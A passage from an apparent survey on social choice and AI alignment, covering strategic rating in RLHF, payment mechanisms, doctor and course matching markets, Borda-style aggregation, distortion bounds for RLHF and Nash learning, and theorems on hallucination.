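If everyone is honest, the median weights favour X. Rater 1 prefers Y and can get it by claiming not to care about politeness, which lowers the median weight on politeness to 0. Rater 1 gains 0.05 by lying, even with unlimited data. Features of real text are often linked in this way, since a more detailed answer is usually longer and a more cautious one may be less useful.

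Using the median also reduces welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss by two terms. The first shrinks as more raters take part. The second is of order k√(d/n) times a measure of coverage, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so n has to grow faster than k² for this term to shrink. They conclude that the policy approaches the best possible one as both k and n grow.

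That conclusion relies on the median weight being close to the average, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically. But suppose that 60 percent of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 4. The average is 1, so total welfare is highest when the policy has as much of the feature as possible. The median stays at −1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm gives the policy as little of the feature as possible. The median ignores exaggeration, but it also ignores the fact that the 40 percent sincerely care more about the feature.

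### Charging for influence

If strength of preference should count, developers can charge people for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as the departments of a company, that pay a provider to train one shared model. Each group reports its size and its reward model. The provider maximizes the total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

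Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best policy. If a group gives every response some positive value, but not the same value, it can always gain by claiming to value its least favourite response less than it really does. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each group for the loss that its participation causes the others:

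payment = the others' best result without the group − the others' result with it

Suppose the legal department values a formal model at 5 and a chatty one at 0, and the sales department values the chatty one at 3 and the formal one at 0. The provider trains the formal model, and legal pays 3. If legal claimed to value the formal model at 50, nothing would change. If legal valued it at only 2, legal could still get it by claiming 5, but would then pay 3 for something worth 2.

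The payment mechanism makes honesty exactly optimal if the provider uses the reports as given. If noise changes each reported reward by up to ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε in total by misreporting its reward model. Calculating the payments exactly requires one extra training run per group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main run requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but some payments may become negative.

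They tested the mechanism with Meta's language model Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. The groups cared about harmlessness and humour in one test, and about a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the source in the other. The researchers chose from a set of models made by blending two trained ones instead of retraining the model for every report. A group that overstated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the improvement was worth. These results show that the payments work as intended when rewards and money share a scale, but not how real departments would behave.

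*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had shortly before proposed charging individual raters, who would report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) later also considered raters' effort, since a rater can be careless as well as dishonest. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider such schemes often impractical. Charges suit customers buying a model together better than members of the public clicking a feedback button.

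### Do raters lie, and do they coordinate?

These papers prove that raters can gain by lying, but they don't show that raters do lie. Paid raters often have little stake in the finished model and can't see how others have voted, so they probably have more to gain from finishing quickly. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues describe a more ordinary problem. Decades of behavioural research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common for the value judgments that matter most for alignment. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent such answers, since these raters aren't trying to gain anything.

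Strategic lying is more likely when the people giving feedback care about the result, such as companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products or activists who want it to take their side. These people may also work together, and the limit on what each can gain grows with the size of the group. Under Birrell and Pass's rule, if one voter acting alone can gain at most ε, then t voters acting together can gain at most t²ε in total, or tε each, because every false ballot can benefit every member. With ε = 0.001, a hundred voters could gain up to 0.1 each, and for a thousand the guarantee no longer rules anything out. In ordinary RLHF with pooled labels, a bloc of 5 percent of raters can reverse a 52 to 48 split among the rest.

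Payments can also fail to deter a group from misreporting together. Suppose two departments each value the formal model at 1, and a third values the chatty one at 5. If the first two both claim a value of 6, the provider trains the formal model. Each then pays nothing, because the other's claim alone would have been enough for the formal model to win.

Even under the exact version of the median algorithm, raters can gain by making deals with each other. Suppose a model's humour and length can each go up or down by one unit. Rater 1 gives humour a weight of 3 and length −1, rater 2 gives humour −1 and length 3, and rater 3 gives both −5. If all three report honestly, the model gets less of both, and raters 1 and 2 each have a utility of −2. Neither can gain by lying alone. But if each also claims to want what the other cares about most, the model gets more of both, which raises their utilities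 to 2 each and lowers rater 3's from 10 to −10. Developers can make such deals harder by recruiting raters separately and giving them different prompts, but they have much less control over who uses a public feedback button.

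## Two markets where the theorem mattered less than feared

Economists have built systems that usually work in two markets where an impossibility theorem rules out the ideal. One market assigns new doctors to American hospitals, and the other assigns business students to courses.

### Doctors who apply as couples

In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for medical graduates by hiring them earlier and earlier, until students were typically signing contracts two years before they started work. Since the early 1950s, a clearinghouse has matched students to hospitals using rankings from both. By the late 1990s, it was filling about 20,000 jobs a year.

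The clearinghouse looks for a stable matching, in which everyone finds their assignment acceptable and no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assignments. A pair that did could make a private deal and undermine the system. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) reports that successful clearinghouses are generally those that produce stable matchings.

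When everyone applies alone, a method David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 always finds a stable matching. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, until the rejections stop. The result is stable because any hospital a doctor would have preferred has already rejected that doctor for people it ranks higher.

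Couples break this argument, because each member's choice depends on the other's job. Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013), in *Matching with Couples*, give an example with a single couple. Suppose North and South hospitals have one post each. Ana and Ben, a couple, will accept only Ana at North and Ben at South. Carla, who is single, prefers North but would take South. North prefers Ana to Carla, and South prefers Carla to Ben. Then no matching is stable:

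- If the couple have their two posts, Carla has none. Carla would take South, which would rather have Carla than Ben.
- If Carla is at North, South is empty. The couple would take both posts, and both hospitals would agree.
- If the couple have no posts and Carla is at South or unemployed, North is empty, and Carla would rather be there.

A domain restriction would solve the problem. In 2005, Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn showed that a stable matching always exists if every couple treats a better job for either member as an improvement for the couple. In the example, Ana and Ben would then accept North for Ana alone, and Carla could keep South. Klaus and Klijn also showed that no weaker condition on individual couples gives the same guarantee.

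Couples rarely meet this condition, because they want to live in the same place. They may like two jobs in Boston best and two in Los Angeles almost as much, but refuse one in each city. Kojima and colleagues checked the lists of 167 couples who applied for psychology internships through a similar clearinghouse between 1999 and 2007, and found that only one couple satisfied the condition.

### Why stable matchings turned up anyway

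Roth and Peranson designed the algorithm that the doctors' clearinghouse adopted in the late 1990s. It places single applicants first, then adds couples and repairs each instability as it appears. The repairs could repeat forever, so the program checks for loops. Roth and Peranson ran variants of the algorithm on the real lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995, when over 20,000 people applied each year and about 4 percent of them were in couples. Every variant found a stable matching every time. Changing the order in which the program handled applicants changed the results of at most 12 people out of 22,937.

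People would also have gained very little by lying. Under the new algorithm, at most nine applicants in any of the five years Roth and Peranson studied could have done better by cutting their list short. They trace this to the small number of interviews each applicant can attend. They simulated markets without couples, where applicants can gain by lying only if they would get a different job if hospitals made the offers instead. With 15 interviews each and more than 10,000 posts, fewer than 0.1 percent of applicants met that condition. When 1,000 applicants could interview everywhere, more than 90 percent did.

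Kojima and colleagues explain why a stable matching is likely to exist at all. In their model, doctors draw their preferences at random, while hospitals may rank doctors in any order but find all of them acceptable. The chance of a stable matching approaches 1 as the number of hospitals, n, grows, provided that

- the number of single doctors grows no faster than n, and the number of couples grows more slowly than √n;
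- the length of each doctor's list grows no faster than a small multiple of log n;
- no hospital is more than a fixed number of times likelier than another to appear on a doctor's list.

The proof depends on vacancies. When a couple displaces a single doctor, that doctor applies elsewhere, which causes a problem only if the new application displaces a member of a couple. Because doctors list only a few hospitals, many hospitals have empty posts even when doctors outnumber posts. In a large market, the displaced doctor is therefore much more likely to reach an empty post than one of the few posts that couples hold.

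The psychology market fits this description, with an average of 3,010 single applicants, 19 couples and 1,094 programs a year. Each single applicant ranked about eight programs on average. Kojima and colleagues found a stable matching in all nine years. Because of the couples, about 63 single applicants a year, or 2 percent, got a place they liked less.

The theorem explains less about the doctors' market. Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim (2010), in *Matching with Couples Revisited*, point out that about 16,000 single doctors from American institutions and 800 couples took part in 2010, far more couples than the square root of 16,000, which is about 126. Their algorithm reorders the couples when one displaces another. As the market grows, its probability of finding a stable matching approaches 1, even if the number of couples grows almost in proportion to the number of single doctors, as long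 as there are spare posts. But if couples remain a fixed share of the market, the chance that no stable matching exists need not shrink as the market grows.

Couples made up about 4.4 percent of applicants to the doctors' clearinghouse from 1992 to 2009, which looks more like a fixed share than a vanishing one. The clearinghouse's record is still compatible with the theorem, because the chance of failure can be constant and small. In simulations by Ashlagi and colleagues, that chance fell as the share of couples fell. Kojima and colleagues simulated a market about the size of the doctors', with 600 couples and 26,000 posts, and found a stable matching roughly 95 percent of the time.

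Spare posts matter as well. Suppose there are n posts at separate hospitals, n − 1 single doctors and one couple. Everyone will work anywhere, but the couple want two jobs or none. If every hospital ranks the same member of the couple above all the single doctors and the other member below them, no stable matching exists, however large n is. When the couple have jobs, some single doctor has none and can replace the lower-ranked member. When they don't, a post is empty. The lower-ranked member can take it, and the higher-ranked member can replace any single doctor.

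### Changing the number of posts

Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, let the number of posts change instead, so they need no assumption about how many couples there are or what they want. They prove that a stable matching always exists after small changes to the number of posts. However large the market, no hospital gains or loses more than two posts, and the total never falls, and it rises by at most four. In the example, adding a second post at South is enough. Ana and Ben take the jobs they want, and Carla takes the extra one. Carla would still rather be at North, but North prefers Ana.

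The proof starts by letting people hold fractions of jobs. In the example, the couple and Carla each get half of both posts, which is stable in an extended sense. The algorithm then rounds the fractions to whole jobs, without taking work from anyone whose fractions added up to a full job, and adjusts the posts to fit.

In an earlier draft, Nguyen and Vohra (2015) cite an average cost of about $100,000 for each additional resident, so four more residents would cost about $400,000 in a system that spends more than $10 billion. The changes could still hurt individual hospitals, since some internal medicine programs have only four posts and might lose two. The matching is also stable only for the adjusted numbers of posts. Participants who end up with more or fewer partners than they wanted may still have a reason to deviate, as Glitzner (2026) notes in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings*. The fractional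 step can also be slow in the worst case. *Couples can be tractable* (Csáji, Manlove and colleagues, 2023) gives a fast algorithm that changes each hospital by at most one post, but only for a restricted class of couples' preferences.

### Sharing out courses

A business school has to give each student several courses, and the popular ones have too few seats. Budish (2010), in *The combinatorial assignment problem*, summarizes the impossibility theorems in this area as showing that dictatorships are essentially the only rules that are both strategyproof and efficient. An assignment is efficient if no other assignment would help one student without hurting another. In a dictatorship here, students choose in order, and each takes a whole schedule before the next one starts.

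Suppose two students each need two of four courses, A, B, C and D. Each course has one seat, and both students rank them in that order. Whoever chooses first takes A and B, leaving the other with C and D. Drawing the order by lottery gives both students the same chance of going first, but one of them still ends up with the two worst courses.

Harvard Business School instead used a draft in which students submitted rankings and received one course per round, which rewards lying. Suppose you like an obscure seminar best and a popular finance course almost as much. You do better by ranking finance first, because the seminar will still have seats in the second round and the finance course won't. Adding more students doesn't remove this incentive, since the finance course fills up however you rank it. Budish and Cantillon, in *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, confirmed from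 the school's data that students overstated their preference for popular courses.

In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2012) found that this lying caused a significant loss of welfare. Even so, Harvard students did better on average under the draft than they would have under a random-order dictatorship, so insisting on exact honesty would have hurt them more than the lying did. In such a dictatorship, each student picks a whole schedule at once, and those who pick early will take a last course they barely want, even if it is the favourite of someone further back.

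Budish (2011) proposed a mechanism that relaxes several requirements slightly. Students report their preferences over schedules, and each receives a nearly equal budget of artificial money. A computer then looks for course prices at which the number of students in each course roughly matches the number of seats when every student gets their favourite affordable schedule.

In the example, suppose the students' budgets are 102 and 100 points, and A, B, C and D cost 81, 70, 30 and 20. If both students prefer A and D to B and C, the one with 102 points buys A and D for 101. The other can't afford that and buys B and C for 100. With exactly equal budgets, two students with the same preferences would always choose the same schedule, so no prices could divide the seats between them. The small difference in budgets breaks the tie without letting either student take both of the best courses. The second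 student may envy the first, but the envy would disappear if the first gave up course A. Budish calls this property envy bounded by a single good.

Budish proved that suitable prices exist for any preferences and any difference in budgets, however small, if the market need not clear exactly. To measure the error, take the gap between demand and seats for each course, ignoring empty seats in free courses. Square the gaps, add them up and take the square root. The error need never exceed

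√(σM) / 2

where M is the number of courses and σ is either M or twice the largest number of courses a student can take, whichever is smaller. With 350 courses and at most five per student, the bound is about 30. That would allow nine courses to be off by ten seats each, or all 350 by between one and two. The number of students doesn't appear in the formula, so the error becomes relatively less important as a school grows. The mechanism is also strategyproof in the large, unlike Harvard's draft.

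The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the idea on its own students before adopting it. *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?* (Budish and Kessler, 2017) found that students reported their real preferences "accurately enough" to benefit from the mechanism, although their mistakes did noticeable harm. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the finished system and its first two semesters of full use, with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses per semester. The software solved billions of optimization problems while searching for prices. By the paper's measures, the results were fair and efficient, and surveys showed large gains in students' satisfaction and perceived fairness.

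The incentive guarantee was weaker than it first appeared. In a 2023 blog post, *Further progress on course allocation*, Alvin Roth summarizes later work by Budish and others, which found that a mechanism that is strategyproof in a very large market may not be strategyproof in a market of realistic size. The problem seems fixable, and profitable lies were hard to find.

### Five conditions

These two systems, and the cases where similar methods fail, suggest five conditions to look for elsewhere. The conditions are drawn from experience, and no theorem shows that they are sufficient or that all of them are necessary.

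1. There are many participants, and each has little effect on the others. In the psychology market, each couple changed the placement of about three single applicants. Size alone isn't enough, since Harvard's students could gain by lying in a class of any size, and a large share of couples causes trouble in a market of any size.
2. Each participant's preferences involve only a few options. Short lists are what leave vacancies for displaced doctors. In course allocation, the limit on how many courses each student takes keeps the error bound low.
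3. Nobody chooses the hard case on purpose. The large-market theorems assume that doctors' preferences vary at random. If posts were scarce and lists long, someone who controlled every hospital's ranking could rule out a stable matching with a single couple, but no hospital or applicant has an obvious reason to want that. The existence theorems of Nguyen and Vohra and of Budish don't need this condition, because they cover any preferences that doctors or students might have.
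4. Someone can check the outcome after the run. A computer can quickly test whether a given matching is stable, although deciding whether any stable matching exists is NP-hard. A clearinghouse can therefore use an algorithm that sometimes fails, because it will know when that happens. The check relies on the preferences people reported, so it can't detect lies.
5. People can repair the errors before they do much harm. A hospital can add a post, a school can find a few more chairs, and doctors without a place can apply for the remaining vacancies. Repairs also have to keep up with new errors. According to *Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment*, if a school simply reruns Budish's mechanism period after period, the mismatches between demand and seats compound quickly.

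## Using strength of preference and measuring the welfare lost

The doctors' clearinghouse uses only rankings, as does every rule that Arrow's theorem covers. A ranking shows that a rater prefers A to B, but not by how much. Suppose the five raters who rank A, B, C hardly care whether A or B wins, while the four who rank B, C, A think A is terrible. Choosing B then seems sensible, even though seven of the eleven raters prefer A to B.

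### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Suppose instead that the raters report utilities between 0 and 1 and the rule adds them up. The four give B 1, C 0.2 and A 0. The two who rank C, A, B give C 1, A 0.5 and B 0. The first five give A 1 and C 0. If they give B 0.9, the totals are 6 for A, 8.5 for B and 2.8 for C, so B wins. If they give B only 0.1, B's total falls to 4.5 and A wins, although no rater's ranking has changed.

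Adding utilities satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for utilities. Totals are numbers, so they can't cycle, and comparing A with B uses only their utilities. But the total means something only if a unit of utility is worth the same for every rater. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that without this comparability, Arrow's theorem still applies. If each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, a rater who reports 1 for A and 0 for B could just as well report 100 and 0, or 100 and 99. Independence lets the rule use only those two numbers, and rescaling can turn them into any other two in the same order, so the rule can use only the order.

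In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. Suppose the group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The indifference condition makes the group's utility depend only on the individual ones, and expected utility makes that dependence linear. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this result in defence of their own welfare totals.

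Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged, so the comparison between people must come from elsewhere. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, sets out further objections. We can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering them the choice, but the only comparable test for utilities uses gambles, which may reveal a taste for risk rather than strength of preference. People also have more reason to lie about utilities than about rankings, since exaggerating can help them even when there are only two options. The economist Lionel Robbins rejected measurable utility in 1932 because nobody knew how to determine it, and Arrow followed him.

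### Inferring strength from a ranking

Maskin proposes inferring strength of preference from rankings. If a rater ranks A, C, B, the gap between A and B is probably wider than if the rater ranks A, B, C, because C falls between them. Maskin proves that the expected gap is wider if nothing known beforehand distinguishes the alternatives. Arrow's independence condition prevents a rule from using this information. Maskin's weaker version lets the collective ranking of A against B depend on both how each rater ranks A against B and how many alternatives each rater puts between them.

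The Borda count satisfies the weaker condition. A rater who prefers A to B adds one point to A's lead over B, plus one for each alternative between them. When one of the five raters in the first section moved C between A and B, that rater's contribution to A's lead rose from 1 to 2. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets the weaker condition along with some common requirements, such as covering every profile and treating all voters and all alternatives alike. Those requirements are needed because a dictatorship also meets the weaker condition. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other kinds of exception. The mathematician Donald Saari traces most voting paradoxes to a loss of vital information.

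The weaker condition still prevents spoilers. In Maskin's example, 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so the weaker condition requires the same result between Kasich and Trump in both, and plurality voting violates it.

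With chatbot responses, the number of alternatives ranked between two responses is a less reliable clue to how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, and the developers add two paraphrases of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A's supporters rank B directly below A, but B's supporters rank both paraphrases between B and A, so the Borda count gives each of B's supporters three times the weight of each of A's. B then wins, because its supporters' total weight is 1.2 (0.4 × 3) against 0.6 for A's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a fix that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, though developers first have to decide how to measure the distance between two texts.

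### Why RLHF follows the Borda count

RLHF already uses this kind of information, whether or not its developers intend it to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda counts when labels depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income, mood or reading of the instructions.

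The reason is the same as for single labels: at the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, all pairs appear equally often and each reward can vary freely, then

sum of p(a, b) = sum of 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where both sums run over every response b other than a. The left side is a's Borda count divided by the number of raters. With 1/2 added to both sides for the missing case where b is a itself, the right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so the rewards follow the Borda counts. Ernst Zermelo had found the underlying equation in the 1920s, while working on how to rate chess players.

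This is why RLHF picks B for the eleven raters, even though seven of them prefer A. That choice is right under the first set of utilities above and wrong under the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are random, independent and distributed alike for every response. Their example of a failure is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or leave it out. Most of the customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer to read about something else. Suppose the utilities are:

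| Group | Share of users | Mention the grant | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Low income | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.48 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average. Suppose users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reward equal to β times the user's utility, so that a higher β means more reliable choices. If β is 10, high-income users choose to leave the grant out 73 percent of the time, and low-income users almost always choose to mention it. Overall, 58 percent of the labels are for leaving it out, so RLHF trains the chatbot not to mention the grant.

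If β is 1, 53 percent of the labels favour mentioning the grant, and mentioning it is the right answer. Noisy choices reveal strength of preference because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. When people choose reliably, a mild preference produces nearly as many labels as a strong one.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. With β at 10, identical users who each preferred leaving the grant out by 0.034 would produce the same 58 percent, and for them leaving it out would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. This is another impossibility theorem, but here we can calculate how much welfare is lost.

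### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with a ratio from voting theory:

distortion = the largest value, over all populations of users, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method)

A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible. In the Pell Grant example, the ratio is 0.6/0.48, or 1.25, so RLHF with β at 10 has a distortion of at least 1.25.

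In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, users choose in the same way as in the Pell Grant example, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many responses. To see why, let β be 10. Suppose 4.8 percent of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The strong preferences of the few then exactly balance the weak preferences of the many, and every comparison is an even bet. A is worth 0.048 on average, and each other response is worth 0.0095, about a fifth as much. But the labels look like coin tosses, so a method can find A only by luck.

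Nash learning, the self-play method that aims at a maximal lottery, achieves exactly D. The proof bounds the curve that turns differences in utility into choices by straight lines. If policy x has average utility U(x) and policy y has U(y), then

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 − s × U(y))

where 1/4 is the curve's steepest slope and s is its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1. Let x be the Nash policy and y the best possible one. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4s) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4s) equals D.

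RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice D. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the same results as RLHF in this analysis.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning (the best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF |
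|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These figures apply to training with no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, called the reference model. The usual penalty on such movement has the same effect as a limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning still achieves a distortion of D under this limit, measured against the best policy within it. The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound for some ways of choosing the compared pairs.

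Their example has three responses. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, and a tiny minority values only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never writes C, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training therefore effectively chooses between A and B, whose rewards depend on how often each beats C. Both rarely beat C, so a few votes from the minority can put B ahead. With β at 10, three such users in ten thousand are enough, and RLHF then chooses B, which is worth less than a three-hundredth as much as A. This result requires a severe mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the model writes. If developers draw the comparisons from the reference model itself, nobody yet knows whether the distortion can be this bad.

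Milder versions of the problem may be common. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Varying how often each answer would appear in comparisons could change the Borda order for 306 questions (20 percent) and the top answer for 136.

### Recovering the average

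Methods can do better than these bounds in two ways, by assuming more about the population or by collecting more from each rater. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take the first approach in *The Sign Estimator*. They assume that utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then prefers the response with the higher average utility, and the labels split evenly if the averages are equal. Their method therefore fits rewards to agree with as many labels as possible and ignores the size of each reward gap.

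If the symmetry assumption holds, the method recovers the order of the average utilities given enough data. If utilities are also weighted sums of known features, the error in the direction of the weights is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 personas played by a language model, using real people's answers to a long survey. The order given by the learned rewards differed from the personas' true average preference on just under 8 percent of pairs, compared with about 13 percent for standard RLHF. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which suggests the method tolerates some departure from it.

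Symmetry is a strong domain restriction. It forces the majorities to follow the order of average utility, so they can't cycle. The eleven raters' majorities do cycle, and the method would return A, B, C for them, the order that overrules the fewest votes. In the Pell Grant example, preferences are asymmetric because a few users care a great deal and many care slightly. The method follows the 58 percent and leaves the grant out, as RLHF does.

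Shirali and colleagues collect more information instead. Suppose each panel has one member from each of several equally large groups, all its members compare the same two responses, and the developers keep only the unanimous panels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that a unanimous panel chose x rather than y are exp(β × the sum of the members' utility gaps). A unanimous panel is therefore more likely to choose the response with the higher total utility, so training on these panels recovers the average utility.

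If each panel in the Pell Grant example has four high-income users and one low-income user, the gaps in favour of mentioning the grant add up to 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. With β at 10, the odds that a unanimous panel favours mentioning it are exp(6), or about 400 to 1. But only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, so the developers discard more than 99 percent of the labels they paid for. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method of this kind that trains the model directly and always finds the right policy has to discard every disagreement. Developers can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the models, but they then have to know who belongs to which group. In a test with Meta's Llama-3-8B and three invented groups that preferred different lengths of text, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average preference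 from 67 to 72 percent.

A less demanding version needs only two labels from the same person, enough to estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to detect disagreement with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Developers can then judge a response by the low end of its range. They trained the model on labels that mixed two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer higher 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a standard reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

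### How much does a bound tell developers?

Developers can use distortion to choose between imperfect methods, which Arrow's theorem doesn't help them do. By this measure, Nash learning is better than RLHF. Developers can also use distortion to estimate how much they could gain from better data. If β is 1, Nash learning guarantees 92 percent of the best achievable average, so more elaborate labelling can add little.

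The guarantee weakens as raters become more reliable. If they choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee falls to 43 percent. With β at 10, it is 20 percent. People who rate chatbots probably recognize a worthless answer nearly every time, so the bound may be weakest in the cases developers care about most.

The calculation also assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which Robbins rejected. It puts everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 and uses the same β for everyone, so two people with equally strong preferences would appear to differ in strength of preference if one rated more carefully than the other. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. In the example with the coin-toss labels, the best response is worth five times as much as the others, but the difference is less than 0.04 on the scale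 from 0 to 1.

A guarantee about the average can also permit disasters. A model that gives a perfect answer 93 percent of the time and a catastrophic one, worth 0, the other 7 percent would satisfy the 92 percent guarantee. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a sharper bound that rules this out when people agree. With unlimited data, Nash learning loses at most D − 1 times the difference between the average utility if everyone could have their own favourite response and the best average that a single policy can achieve. If everyone has the same favourite and the limit on changing the model allows that response, both the difference and the loss are zero. In the Pell Grant example with β at 10, D alone guarantees an average of only 0.12, the sharper bound guarantees 0.28, and the actual average is 0.48.

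Brodkey and colleagues also extend the guarantee to each of several groups of users, which may overlap, by letting the model's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. A chatbot that knew each student's income could mention the grant only to those who need it. This would achieve an average of 0.68, more than any single answer can. The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, the best single lottery over coffees was worth 1.08 times what their method delivered and 1.28 times what ordinary Nash learning delivered.

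## Must a language model make false statements?

Users may disagree about whether a chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, but the size of the grant is a fact that doesn't depend on their preferences. A model that invents a figure for it is hallucinating, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems that seem to make hallucination unavoidable. But a program that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so each theorem must include a condition that this program fails to meet. Relaxing that condition may offer a way around the theorem.

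### A truth built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that returns some answer to every question. The paper assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and counts any other answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the correct answer.

Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. List the models down the side of a table and the questions along the top, then choose the true answers so that each one contradicts an entry on the diagonal:

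| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on, however long the list of models is. If answers can be any text, the true answer to question n can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. More training doesn't help, because the list can include every stage of a model's training as a separate model.

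A computer can work out this truth if it can generate the list of models. No program can list all the computable models that always give an answer, so for their most general theorem Xu and colleagues construct a separate computable truth for each computable model and prove that the model is wrong about it infinitely often.

The proof thus starts with a model and constructs facts that contradict it. The theorem covers every computable truth, much as Arrow's theorem covers every profile, and it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the facts of our own world. Xu and colleagues infer that nobody can eliminate hallucination in practice, since their formal world is part of the real one. But the theorem guarantees errors only about the constructed facts, which need not include birthdays or drug doses.

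Xu and colleagues make a stronger case for particular hard tasks. For example, a complete list of the 30-letter strings that use only two letters has over a billion entries, and the list doubles with each extra letter. Any model whose running time grows more slowly than the list must fail to produce it at some length, but the model could decline the task. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets extra information from a database or other tools.

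### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the impossibility result by constructing a single ground truth about which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. They also prove that training can still bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero.

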